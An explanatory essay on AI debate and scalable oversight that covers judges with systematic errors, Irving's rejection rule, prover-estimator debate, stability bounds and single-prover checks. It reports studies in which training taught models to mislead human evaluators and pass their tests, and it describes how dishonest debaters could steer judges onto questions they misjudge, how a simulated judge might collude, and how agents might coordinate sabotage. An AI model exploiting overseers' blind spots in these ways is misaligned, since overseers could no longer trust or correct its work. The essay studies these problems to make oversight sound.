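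None of these formats came from an AI system trying to get a false claim accepted. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) came closer by pairing wrong answers with explanations written to persuade. Its 205 participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. When they relied mainly on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with averages of 4.53 and 4.59. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. These are ratings of trust and not results of checks, but they support checking against something the reviewer has independently of the AI system, such as the original booking records.

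Training can produce misleading answers even if nobody asks for them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on rewards that imitated human approval, then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. On questions about a long text, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after one kind of training and from 46.7% to 70.2% after another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Evaluators put in at least as much effort as before, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase.

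Many of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. In these cases, the evaluators may have run their tests perfectly, and the weakness lay in q. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, so training favoured programs that passed the kind of tests people tend to write. The schedule review avoids this problem because the organiser draws at random from a complete list that the AI system can't change. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which would tend to lower c. The approval rates combine both effects and concern whole answers, so they don't give a value of c for a small check.

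Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found a similar effect of training when language models were the raters. They looked at wrong answers to school-level maths problems that the raters had accepted before seeing any reasoning. After reading the reasoning, the raters caught 72% of these errors at an earlier stage of training, but only 60% after training on preferences between answers. In a test with 19 students and harder problems, reading the reasoning changed human accuracy only slightly, from 83.6% to 80.9%.

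The best protection for c is probably to give the AI system less control over what the reviewer sees. In the schedule review, the system could supply only the locations of two entries, and the organiser could open the originals side by side in a fixed layout. Software could even compare the times, but if it can run the whole check, the organiser is hardly needed and their slip rate hardly matters. A person is most useful when a check takes judgment, such as deciding whether a flaw in a caffeine study is serious. For such checks, it is much harder to justify any value of q or c, and Zhang and colleagues leave contested judgments outside their guarantees.

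## The judge who is reliably wrong on some unknown questions

Zhang and colleagues assume that the reviewer has a good chance of doing each check correctly, whatever the AI system writes. The owner who always reads the German hotel's "1.250" as €1.25 will always get line 618 wrong. This kind of judge answers most questions correctly but gets the same few wrong every time, and the developer doesn't know which few. The cause may be ignorance, as with the receipt, or a bias of the kind *Confirmation bias* describes.

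### From a rare mistake to a lost debate

Suppose the owner might face a million questions about expenses and is reliably wrong on 1,000 of them. The owner errs on an average of one in a thousand questions picked at random. But if a dishonest debater chooses the question and can reach one of those 1,000, the owner errs every time, even if the debate is repeated.

The argument has four premises:

1. The owner always gets a certain question wrong.
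2. The rules let the dishonest debater steer the dispute to that question.
3. The dishonest debater can predict that the owner will rule in its favour there.
4. The ruling on that question settles the debate.

If all four hold, the dishonest side is certain to win. The first holds by assumption for this kind of judge, but each of the others can fail.

Whether Bob can reach a bad question depends on the report. If its 1,024 lines are a random draw from the million questions, there is about a 36% chance that they include none of the 1,000 the owner gets wrong. In the other 64% of cases, a dishonest Bob has at least one line to steer to. An owner who is right 99.9% of the time can therefore cause an honest Alice to lose on nearly two reports in three. (Unless a source is named, the calculations in this section are illustrations, not published results.) Alice may be able to avoid the bad line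 by supporting the amount with a bank statement instead of the receipt, provided the instructions give her that choice. The verifier could also pick the line at random instead of letting Bob choose. A single misread line would then come up in only one debate in 1,024, but a single false line would come up just as rarely, so Bob could no longer rely on one answer to expose a false total.

To satisfy the premise about prediction, Bob only needs to know that the owner will side with him on line 618. He doesn't need to know that the owner is mistaken about German receipts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that honest debaters can predict the human's answers, and a dishonest debater with the same skill has all the knowledge it needs. Even a debater that at first chooses questions without predicting the answers will find mistakes during training. If the human errs on one question in 1,000, a training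 run of 100,000 debates includes about 100 undeserved wins, and training reinforces each of them. The debater may also learn what the winning questions have in common, such as a German address.

The ruling on one line doesn't always settle the matter. If Alice claims only that most lines are reasonable, she can concede line 618 and still win. She may also be able to explain to the owner how Germans write numbers. If the explanation works, the owner will correctly judge a receipt that he or she misjudged without it. In a formal model, the receipt alone and the receipt with the explanation are two different questions.

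A dishonest Alice has a harder task than a dishonest Bob, because he needs only one misjudged line to defeat a true report, while she has to fit all of her falsehoods into misjudged lines. Suppose the hotel stay on line 618 was unreasonable, so that its €1,250 belongs in the total. Alice enters it as €1.25 and reports a total that is €1,248.75 too low. Bob traces the error to line 618, the owner misreads the receipt as €1.25, and Alice wins. If she had lowered the total by any other amount, some other line would have to be wrong too, and an honest Bob would choose that one. But if the owner misreads ten lines, Alice can misstate any combination of them, so she can choose from up to 1,023 false totals.

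### Errors in the worst places and errors in random places

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by asking whether debate could also cope with an oracle that answers some questions incorrectly, a problem that their theorem for random answers only partly addresses. They suggested two versions. In one, the errors may fall on any small subset of the questions. In the other, the errors can be arbitrary, but they affect a random subset of the questions.

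The two versions need different remedies. Suppose the instructions are to ask the owner each question in three wordings and take the majority answer. If the owner errs randomly and independently on one wording in a thousand, the majority is wrong on about three lines in a million. A report of 1,024 lines then has only about a 0.3% chance of containing a misjudged line, compared with 64% when each question is asked once. If the errors can fall anywhere, the same 1,000 wrong answers can make the majority wrong on 500 lines, by spoiling two wordings of each.

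Real mistakes tend to cluster. An owner who misreads one German receipt will misread the next one, however the question is worded, so the errors aren't random. But nobody placed them where they would do the most damage to this year's report either. Allowing for errors in arbitrary places is the cautious choice, because it covers clusters too.

If the judge's errors can be anywhere, there are claims that no debate protocol can settle. Suppose the true total depends on whether the €400 flight on line 700 was a business trip, and the owner says that it was. In one possible world the owner is right and Alice's total is true. In another the flight was a holiday, so the owner is wrong and the same total is false. The owner gives the same answers in both worlds. A dishonest Bob in the first world can argue exactly as an honest Bob would in the second, and a dishonest Alice in the second can argue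 exactly as an honest Alice would in the first. The debate is then the same in both worlds, so the verifier accepts with the same probability, p. Completeness requires p to be at least c and soundness requires it to be at most s, which is impossible because c is greater than s.

The solution is to find another question, perhaps about the employee's calendar, that the owner answers correctly and whose correct answer differs between the two worlds. If no such question exists, no protocol can be both complete and sound for the claim.

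### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Geoffrey Irving proposed giving up completeness. His May 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models the human as a function H: X → ΔY, where X is the set of questions, Y the set of answers and ΔY the set of probability distributions over answers. He starts from a set of instructions N that would be safe if the human never erred, or perhaps if the human made only random errors, but is unsafe given the errors the human actually makes. The developer can then change the rules of the debate, or keep them and rewrite N into a more robust set of instructions M. Either way, the developer has to assume something about the errors, because no procedure works if the judge may be wrong about everything.

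Irving's candidate assumption is that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, where a distribution μ sets how much each question counts. If μ gives equal weight to a million questions and ε is 0.001, H may be wrong on any 1,000 of them or fewer. The assumption doesn't need to cover questions that developers already know H gets wrong, since they can deal with those mistakes by other means.

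He then adds a rule to a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob chooses a classifier R that marks each possible question as rejected or not. When the debate reaches a rejected question, Bob may replace the human's answer with any answer. The rejected questions may make up at most a fraction ε of μ.

An honest Bob needs this, although it appears to favor a dishonest one. Suppose Alice's claim is false and the human judge is wrong on at most an ε fraction of questions. Bob can reject exactly the questions that the judge gets wrong and supply the correct answers. The debate then proceeds as though the judge never erred, and Alice loses. The protocol is therefore sound with respect to the truth, not only the human's opinions as in the plain oracle model.

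This makes true claims harder to defend, because a dishonest Bob gets the same power. According to Irving, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. He gives no proof, but the reason is that if some permitted set of changed answers would overturn every argument she has, Bob makes those changes. A loss for Alice therefore doesn't show that her claim is false. The developer can hold another debate about the opposite claim, and if that claim loses too, it is sensible to conclude that the human's answers don't settle the question.

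An exact total over 1,024 lines cannot be guaranteed under these rules, because changing one answer changes the total. The two-worlds argument shows that this limit is not specific to Irving's protocol, since no protocol can guarantee a claim that one undetectable mistake could reverse.

### Which questions count

Bob has to change more answers to defeat the claim that most of the lines are reasonable, and whether he can depends on which questions μ covers. Suppose 900 of the 1,024 lines are reasonable. Bob has to change 388 answers to bring the number down to half. If μ covers only the lines of this report, an ε of 0.001 allows him to change one answer, and Alice wins easily. If μ covers all million questions about expenses, the same ε allows him to change 1,000, so he can reject 388 lines of this report and Alice loses.

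More generally, Bob can rewrite every question an argument relies on if their total weight is below ε. So a broad μ makes a claim about one company's expenses nearly impossible to defend, however strongly the evidence supports it.

Narrowing μ weakens Bob but requires a much stronger assumption about the human. An owner who is right about 99.9% of all expenses may be wrong about 400 lines of a report from a German trade fair. For that report the true error rate is 39%, and a protocol that allows Bob one correction isn't sound. The developer can defend many claims only by making an assumption that may well be false, because the assumption that is easy to believe leaves few defensible claims.

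Irving raises a related difficulty about where μ comes from. It could be a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally face, or the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge. He calls these "super different". Debaters might steer towards strange questions that almost never come up in ordinary life. The human could get nearly all of those wrong, so a low error rate on natural questions doesn't make the debate safe.

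The more the debaters can distort the mix of questions, the less protection a low natural error rate offers. If debate makes no question more than r times as common as it is under μ, the error rate among debated questions is at most rε. With ε = 0.1%, a tenfold distortion gives at most 1%. If Bob steers every debate to a single question whose natural share is one in a million, r is a million and the bound is useless because it exceeds 100%.

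Developers can always observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters and recording the questions that reach the judge, whereas they may never know the natural distribution precisely. But they can't tell from the questions alone how many the human gets wrong, so the error limit remains an assumption for both distributions. The induced distribution also changes whenever the debaters do. A developer who has checked last month's questions knows less about this month's if training has continued, particularly since training rewards a debater for finding questions that the judge gets wrong.

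### A copy of Bob called Cliff

Even with a suitable μ, Bob can't just hand over his classifier, because a complete list of rejections for 100-bit questions has 2¹⁰⁰ entries. If he decides case by case instead, he can reject any question the debate reaches and claim it was always one of the few he was allowed to reject.

Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination. An AI system can be saved in its current state and consulted later, so the saved state can take the place of the list:

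1. The debaters receive the claim.
2. The developer takes a snapshot of Bob and calls it Cliff.
3. The verifier draws questions from μ and asks Cliff about each one, to check that he doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate. When they reach a question for the human, the verifier asks Cliff whether he rejects it. If he does, Bob supplies the answer.

Cliff returns to the saved state after every question, so he can't adjust his rejections to the course of the debate. Alice can predict which questions he will reject and choose an argument that doesn't depend on them. The sampling in step 3 takes computing time but no human time, because the verifier needs only Cliff's rejections, not the correct answers. In a sample of 20,000 questions, Cliff would reject about 20 if his rejection rate were 0.1% and about 40 if it were 0.2%.

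Irving acknowledges that this is hard for Cliff, who must have a sensible policy for every question before anyone knows where the debate will go. It would be easier to build the policy during the debate and give each branch of the argument its own share of the permitted rejections, but Irving isn't sure how to do this because questions in different branches can overlap. Suppose the owner's view of client dinners comes up in 40 branches. If Bob rejects that question, he has to treat it the same way in all 40, and it is unclear which branch's share the rejection should come out of.

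Real debaters also have limited computing power, and Irving is less confident about what holds for them. They can consider only sets of errors that have an efficient description. "Receipts with German number formats" is such a set, and many human biases may be too. If the human's mistakes follow no pattern that Bob can compute, he can't reject them. A dishonest Alice with similar limits might not be able to find them either, but nobody has shown that her limits make up for his.

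### Setting ε without an answer key

Irving wants assumptions about people that are sensible in advance and can be checked by experiment. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could check ε. For many of the questions developers want to ask people, there is no source of correct answers to compare with people's answers.

Irving replied with two options. The first applies in cases where spending more gives more accurate answers, for example by paying a team of experts to take more time. Comparing ordinary judges with such a team gives some idea of ε if the developer knows μ, which Irving admits is hard. The judges' error rate is at most their rate of disagreement with the team plus the team's own error rate. If the judges and the team agree on all 3,000 questions drawn from μ, the rate of disagreement is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But the comparison can't measure the mistakes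 they share, which no extra effort would reveal.

The other option is for a developer to increase ε until it starts to hinder progress on some task, such as AI safety research, and then reduce it a little. Irving says that this "isn't amazing", though he expects developers to set several safety parameters this way. Its weakness is that the chosen value doesn't depend on how often people are wrong. If the human errs on 2% of questions and useful work stops once ε passes 1%, the developer will choose a value below 1%, and the guarantee will not hold.

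Dai also asked what kinds of questions have an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors, and offered a discouraging analogy in which the human is replaced by an oracle that knows whether any computer program halts. The debate is about one program, T, and μ gives equal weight to all programs. Only a tiny fraction of programs have answers that bear on T, so Bob can reject them all and stay within his limit. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim about T without the oracle. The 388 expense lines pose the same problem. Irving's reply addressed the choice of ε but not the analogy.

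Dai noted that the analogy assumes Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question. In the version with Cliff, he does. A possible change that neither of them discusses is to take the snapshot before the debaters learn the topic. In principle, an honest Bob loses nothing, because the set of questions the human gets wrong doesn't depend on the topic. A dishonest Bob can no longer aim at today's report. If the lines of the company's reports follow μ on average, he can reject at most 0.1% of them on average, and therefore 388 lines out of 1,024 in at most about one report in 380. The change would fail if questions from debates look different from questions drawn from μ, because Cliff could then reject everything that looks like a debate and still pass the sampling test.

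Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected to the idea that the judge has a fixed set of wrong answers. People make more mistakes when tired, rushed, stressed or manipulated, and their mistakes also depend on their skills and the difficulty of the task. Some of these influences cause nearly random errors, while manipulation causes errors in a direction the manipulator chooses. The formal model can account for part of this by treating a receipt with a flattering introduction as a separate question from the same receipt without one. But that multiplies the number of questions, and a debater writes many of them, so it is even harder to say what a natural distribution of questions would be.

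### Later protocols

Several later protocols solve other problems but not this one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with arguments whose flaw neither debater can find, but it models the human as a black box that gives one fixed answer to each question, and it counts that answer as correct. In October 2026, Li and colleagues strengthened the guarantees for the same class of problems, so that the guarantees hold for every individual question instead of on average. Li and colleagues also count the human's answer to any leaf question as correct.

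Chen and colleagues come closer to modelling this judge, since their proofs tolerate a small fraction of wrong answers, whichever questions those fall on. They measure the fraction over the questions that come up in the computation, so they don't need a natural distribution of questions. In Irving's terms, this is a narrow distribution μ. It carries the same risk, because the human has to be right about nearly all the questions in this particular computation, one of which is about a German trade fair.

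### What training does to the remaining mistakes

The judge's mistakes can affect the verdict of a single debate. When verdicts serve as rewards, the mistakes also affect what the AI system learns, and random errors have very different effects from systematic ones.

If a random 10% of the owner's rulings are wrong, a true answer still earns the reward 90% of the time and a false one only 10%, so Buhl and colleagues expect such errors to "wash out over the course of training". But if the owner always misreads German receipts, more training reinforces the false answers about them.

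Buhl and colleagues' safety case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A model that simulates human judges decides most of the debates, which adds another possible source of systematic error. They therefore need a bound on how far human judgment departs from reality and another on how far the simulation departs from human judgment. For the first, they suggest trial debates in subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. They caution that this evidence might fail because judges who do well in mathematics may do badly where nobody can check them, judges may have biases that nobody has thought to test for, and it isn't clear how low the error rate has to be. For the simulation, the main worry is that the model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system in training.

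Since nobody can tell where the human signal fails, Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if it had the worst possible effect. They then argue that a small number of bad actions can't do unacceptable damage in the setting they describe. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1%, so about ten are bad. If sabotaging a research project takes 50 bad actions, the project is safe on average even when the agent coordinates its ten perfectly. The argument needs a real upper limit on the error rate, and a limit measured on natural questions isn't enough. They specify that human input has to be reliable over the questions that people actually judge.

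One of Buhl and colleagues' safeguards requires a research paper from the agent to pass n separate debates before the company uses it. This works well against random errors, but not against a false paper that passes because of something the judges always get wrong. They recognise that a saboteur would need such a paper to succeed, but argue that the agent couldn't produce one in their setting. They also propose letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased, which is similar to Irving's rejection rule but simpler. They think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which would leave mostly minor errors. Still, they expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish.

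*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which shares three of its four authors with the safety case, is less optimistic. It is about AI agents that carry out safety research, including judging whether the next generation of AI is safe to deploy. Much of this work consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Training on human approval makes work look right to the people who judge it, so according to the paper, the remaining errors are likely to be those that reviewers miss.

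Suppose an untrained system makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 90. If training removes those 90 and changes nothing else, the system is much better, but its work looks perfect to reviewers because they miss the ten errors that remain. If training removes the 90 but replaces some of them with errors that are harder to see, the total may hardly fall, and reviewers still find nothing wrong. The reviewers can't tell the two cases apart. Wen and colleagues found that people approved more wrong answers after a system was trained, which suggests that replacement does occur.

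The paper gives further reasons to expect mistakes that people miss. AI systems may err in ways that no human colleague would, such as naming a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They may also rely on arguments that people can't follow, and produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

In other sciences, mistakes that a whole field shares are often discovered eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the ether, until experiments and a better theory led physicists to abandon the idea. *Automated Alignment* argues that safety research can't count on such correction, because an overly optimistic assessment may not be discovered until a dangerous system is deployed.

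Debate is supposed to help by breaking hard judgments into easier ones, but some of the pieces will still be matters of judgment. *Automated Alignment* gives the example of deciding how relevant a particular experiment is to whether a new model is scheming. Experts may disagree about this, and an error can invalidate the whole assessment. According to the paper, current protocols assume that one person can answer each such question clearly and correctly. The paper still considers decomposition useful as long as people judge the pieces better than the whole, but it leaves open how often they do in safety research.

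The argument about optimisation applies most directly to a system with a reviewer and no opponent. In a debate, training also rewards Bob for finding Alice's errors, so a mistake that people simply overlook is unlikely to help her win. She needs one that the owner will still misjudge after Bob has pointed to the line and the owner has looked at the receipt. Such mistakes are probably far rarer. But Bob also gains from them when Alice is telling the truth, so both debaters, once trained, will look for them.

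## Arguments that survive a few wrong judgments

One misread receipt can overturn the claim that a company overspent by exactly €41,300, but the claim that most of its expenses were reasonable can hold even if hundreds of them are misjudged. Several recent protocols accept only arguments whose verdict doesn't change too easily when some judgments are wrong, and they measure how easily it changes with a number, ρ (rho).

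### Measuring how delicate an argument is

Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption in a study is justified, and everyone has agreed to accept this if most of the 90 published papers on the subject support the assumption. Alice says that 60 do. If her main claim is false, at most 45 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 15 of her 60. A sub-claim picked at random from the 60 is therefore false with probability at least 1/4. For this argument, ρ is 4.

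If a claim instead requires all n of its sub-claims to be true, one false sub-claim makes it false. When only one is false, a random pick finds it with probability 1/n, so ρ is n for such a conjunction. ρ can also be large for a majority. Li and colleagues give the example of 50 supporting papers out of 99, where ρ is 50 because a single mistake would reverse the result.

For the general definition, call a set of sub-claims sensitive if reversing the answers to all of them at once changes the verdict. Give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest possible total weight:

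ρ = min Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every sensitive set.

In the majority example, each of the 60 supporting papers gets a weight of 1/15, for a total of 4. In the conjunction, each sub-claim needs a weight of 1, for a total of n. Complexity theorists call this quantity fractional block sensitivity, and they used it to study how many questions a randomized verifier must ask to check an untrusted proof.

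The same number, ρ, limits how far errors can spread. If the judge misjudges each sub-claim with probability at most e, the verdict is wrong with probability at most ρe, even if the mistakes tend to occur together. Suppose a judge misjudges a random 15 of the 60 supporting papers on 4% of days and makes no mistakes on other days. The judge is then wrong about each paper only 1% of the time but wrong about the verdict 4% of the time, which reaches the limit. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls an argument ρ-stable if errors can grow by at most a factor of ρ, and proves that this definition is equivalent to the one with weights.

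The value of ρ depends on the answers as well as the rule for combining them. The claim that a conference schedule meets all 100 of its requirements has ρ = 100. The opposite verdict, that the schedule breaks at least one requirement, has ρ = 1, because overturning it requires changing the answer about the broken requirement.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Stability was introduced to deal with flaws that the debaters cannot locate, rather than with human error. In the midpoint and cross-examination protocols, Bob must find the false part of Alice's story by working through every step in a form that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that this form can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system itself can reach the answer in a few steps. The debaters would then have to break the argument down as they go and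 expand only one path through it, and Bob may not know which path contains the flaw.

This can go wrong with the number RSA-2048, for example. Quick tests establish that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. Alice claims that it has no factors other than 1 and itself. She splits this into two claims, that no such factor lies below some number X and that none lies from X upwards within the range that needs checking. Bob knows that at least one of these is false, but not which. If he could reliably pick the false one at every split, he could factor the number. He has to guess, so the debate almost certainly ends at a small interval that contains no factor. The human correctly confirms this, and Alice wins even though her original claim is false.

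Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They don't think the factoring example itself would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. But they were able to construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and could not see how to tell these arguments from honest ones.

The recipe starts with an answer that the debater must defend, whether or not it is true. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the sub-claim is false, assuming it should help support the answer. After many repetitions, the debater either has a true claim to defend or has collected enough false assumptions to defend a false one.

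Rejecting every long argument that depends on all of its steps would stop this, but honest arguments often have the same form. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when a random search would find a flaw. The argument must be either small or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong, and stability measures that robustness numerically.

### Betting on the estimates

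In prover-estimator debate, which *Avoiding Obfuscation* introduced in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only states how likely he thinks each sub-claim is, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice bets that Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high or too low, or declines to bet.
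3. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates the probability of each.
4. If Bob's new estimates imply a different probability for the current claim, Alice wins or loses money depending on whether she bet in the right direction.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. In the last round, the human's answer takes the place of the new estimates.

Suppose Alice divides the possible values of RSA-2048's smaller factor into ten ranges that are equally likely to contain it, and claims that none of them contains it. Bob gives each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. All his estimates are wrong, since each true probability is either 0 or 1, but Alice doesn't know whether any given estimate is too high or too low, so she gains nothing on average by betting against them.

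The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round and reach 1 in the last. At the start, Alice also receives a small reward of ρ^−(d+1) if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate, where d is the number of levels in the argument. The corrected version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves two guarantees:

- **Completeness:** if Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable at every level, she can earn at least ρ^−(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
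- **Soundness:** for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average payoff, over all questions, to at most ρ^−(d+1) times the share she answers correctly, plus a margin that he can shrink by computing more.

Alice therefore earns the most by answering correctly. Soundness doesn't require her argument to be stable, so an unstable argument can make her lose when her claim is true but doesn't help her win when it is false.

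Completeness needs stability because Bob could otherwise divide a large error into many small ones. If a true claim rests on 100 sub-claims that must all hold, Bob can call it almost certainly false while being off by only one percentage point on each sub-claim, which leaves Alice little to bet against. In a ρ-stable argument, his error can shrink by at most a factor of ρ from one level to the next. The stakes grow by the same factor, so he gains nothing by delaying detection.

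A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in its original definition of stability. The original definition limited how wrong Bob could be about each sub-claim given any possible set of answers to the earlier ones, and it required ρ to be below 1 so that errors shrank on their way up to the main claim. But if Bob says there is a 10% chance that all of Alice's sources are wrong together, his overall estimate for each source is off by ten points, and so is his estimate for the claim they support, however many sources there are. The corrected definition limits the error in each sub-claim's overall probability and allows errors to coincide. Under this definition, ρ is at least 1 for any argument that can be overturned, and whenever ρ is above 1, the reward for telling the truth falls with every level.

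Bob's extra computation also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per step, because he has to represent every combination of answers. Ninety papers would give him 2⁹⁰ combinations, so the protocol only suits arguments with a few sub-claims at each step. Bob must also be able to use whatever Alice knows. Irving concedes in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) that the guarantee fails if Alice is a much stronger or very different model.

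### Testing the argument, then drawing a sub-claim

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 does without estimates and bets. The debaters agree in advance on a limit for ρ and on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote. Each level then has three steps:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into sub-claims and answers each one. She loses if her answers don't imply the claim.
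2. Bob calculates ρ for her answers. If it exceeds the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights tᵢ, and the debate continues with that one.

After d levels, the human answers the question that the debate has reached, and Alice wins if her answer agrees.

An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every time. If her claim is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive set, because correcting them would change the verdict. That set has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob's draw lands on a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies at each level, and the human catches the false claim with probability at least

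ρ^(−d).

For ρ = 4 and d = 5, one run in 1,024 catches a false claim. If the verifier repeats the debate and rejects the claim when Alice loses any run, it needs 3,067 runs to catch a false claim with 95% probability. By comparison, the full argument has 5.9 billion leaf questions if there are 90 papers at each step.

Bob only needs to understand how the argument fits together, so Alice can be much more capable than he is. His strategy also works however Alice plays, whereas in prover-estimator debate his best estimates depend on her strategy, which makes training harder.

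A Bob who cannot find mistakes in the expense report may need many runs to catch a false total, while a Bob who knows which line is wrong needs only one. When Alice splits the total in half ten times, both halves have to be right at each split, so ρ is 2 and d is 10. Bob's guaranteed chance of catching a false total is then 2⁻¹⁰, or one in 1,024 per run. The figure is the same if Alice lists all 1,024 lines in a single step.

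Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that gets people's judgments only by asking for them can do better by more than a constant factor. Suppose every step of an argument has a ρ of at least 4, there are five levels, and no two leaf questions are the same. If Bob and the judge together look up the answers to m leaf questions, there is some set of leaves whose answers, if reversed, would change the main verdict, and the chance that they look at at least one leaf in that set is at most m/1,024. If they see none of those leaves, they cannot tell the real answers from the reversed ones, so to be right at least 95% of the time in both cases, they need at least 922 answers.

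This limit includes the answers that Bob predicts for himself. Cross-examination can still reduce the human's part to one answer, but the debaters would have to work through all 5.9 billion leaves. Li and colleagues suggest that progress will require either making better use of Bob's own abilities or knowing something about how people reach their answers.

### Stability without an opponent

Barbara and colleagues prove that a single prover cannot make checking efficient for computations that depend on every one of the human's answers. Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of those answers change.

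In the simplest version, the prover answers all the questions and commits to the list of answers by sending a short digital fingerprint of it. The prover then shows that the agreed instructions lead from this list to "yes", using a cryptographic method that involves no human. The verifier asks to see about 1/ε randomly chosen entries and puts those questions to the human. If the claim is false, more than a fraction ε of the list must be wrong, so these checks are likely to expose it.

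For example, suppose every expense report has either at least 900 reasonable lines or at most 124. To pass off a bad report as mostly reasonable, a prover has to misstate at least 389 answers, or 38% of them. Seven random checks catch this more than 96% of the time, without help from Bob.

The fingerprint protects only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give versions that work against unlimited provers. These versions need more communication and, if some questions depend on earlier answers, more human answers.

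Robustness is stricter than the condition that Li and colleagues set, because it has to hold for false claims too. A report with 512 reasonable lines out of 1,024 is not robust, since changing one answer would create a majority. In the sampling protocol, such a near tie gives Alice no advantage, because to pass Bob's test she has to claim a wide margin, which takes many false answers.

### When the person at the bottom makes mistakes

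All three protocols treat the human's answers to the leaf questions as correct. The effect of wrong answers follows from the definitions, though nobody seems to have published the calculations below.

Imagine first that people answered every leaf question. If each answer is wrong with probability at most e, the error can grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so the main verdict is wrong with probability at most

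ρ^d × e.

A lemma by Li and colleagues implies that some patterns of mistakes come this close to the worst case when every step has sensitivity ρ. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, a leaf error of 0.01% can grow to 10% at the top, and a leaf error of 0.1% removes the guarantee.

This growth requires mistakes that coincide in just the wrong way. The chance of error shrinks instead if the mistakes are independent. If the judge independently misreads each of the 90 papers with probability 10%, the chance of misjudging 15 or more of the 60 supporting ones is about 0.07%. One level further up, the chance is practically zero. So a stable argument can be far more reliable than the judgments it rests on.

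The sampling protocol doesn't share this advantage, because each run ends with a single human answer. An honest Alice loses a run whenever the human gets that answer wrong, which happens at rate e, while a dishonest Alice may lose only about once in ρ^d runs. As with the reviewer of the conference schedule, the judge's error rate has to be well below the rate at which checks catch a false claim. At e = 0.1%, a true claim survives all 3,067 runs only 4.6% of the time. At 0.01%, it survives 74% of the time, and at 0.001%, 97%.

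The strength of the evidence makes an enormous difference. The table assumes five levels, with 90 sub-claims at each step.

| Evidence at each step | ρ | Runs needed to catch 95% of false claims | Slip rate equal to the guaranteed catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, all 90 in favor | 2 | 95 | 1 in 32 |
| Majority rule, 60 in favor | 4 | 3,067 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Majority rule, 50 in favor | 10 | about 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
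| All 90 have to be true | 90 | about 18 billion | 1 in 5.9 billion |

In the last row, it would be quicker to check every leaf than to draw them at random.

Prover-estimator debate is about as sensitive to slips. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, telling the truth earns Alice 4⁻⁶, or 1/4,096, while the stake in the last round is 1. In the published proof, an honest Alice always bets in the direction of the truth, so a judge who slips at rate e lowers her guaranteed average payoff to 1/4,096 − e, which is negative once e exceeds 0.024%. She can do better by betting only when Bob's estimate is off by more than the judge's slips could offset. The slips then lower her payoff by at most e/ρ, which raises the limit on e to 1 in 1,024. A dishonest Alice can bet that the judge will slip, and she earns e on average if Bob doesn't allow for slips in his estimates.

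The single-prover protocol has only one level of sampling and tolerates judge errors better. In the example with seven checks, a judge who errs on 1% of checks wrongly rejects an honest prover about 7% of the time.

Repeating a question to the judge and taking the majority answer reduces random errors in all of these protocols. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of 21 answers is wrong about once in 740,000 questions. A true claim then survives all 3,067 runs of the sampling protocol 99.6% of the time. This takes about 64,000 human answers, or far fewer if the verifier repeats a question only after Alice has lost a run.

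Repetition doesn't help with systematic errors, but an honest Alice who can predict them can avoid losing runs to them. Suppose the judge always misjudges six of the 60 supporting papers. Alice can adopt the judge's answers and report 54 supporting papers, which is still a majority. But ρ rises from 4 to 54/9 = 6, so she would fail Bob's test if the limit were 4. A developer who expects such mistakes needs a looser limit. If the limit is 6 at every level, catching 95% of false claims takes about 23,000 runs instead of 3,067.

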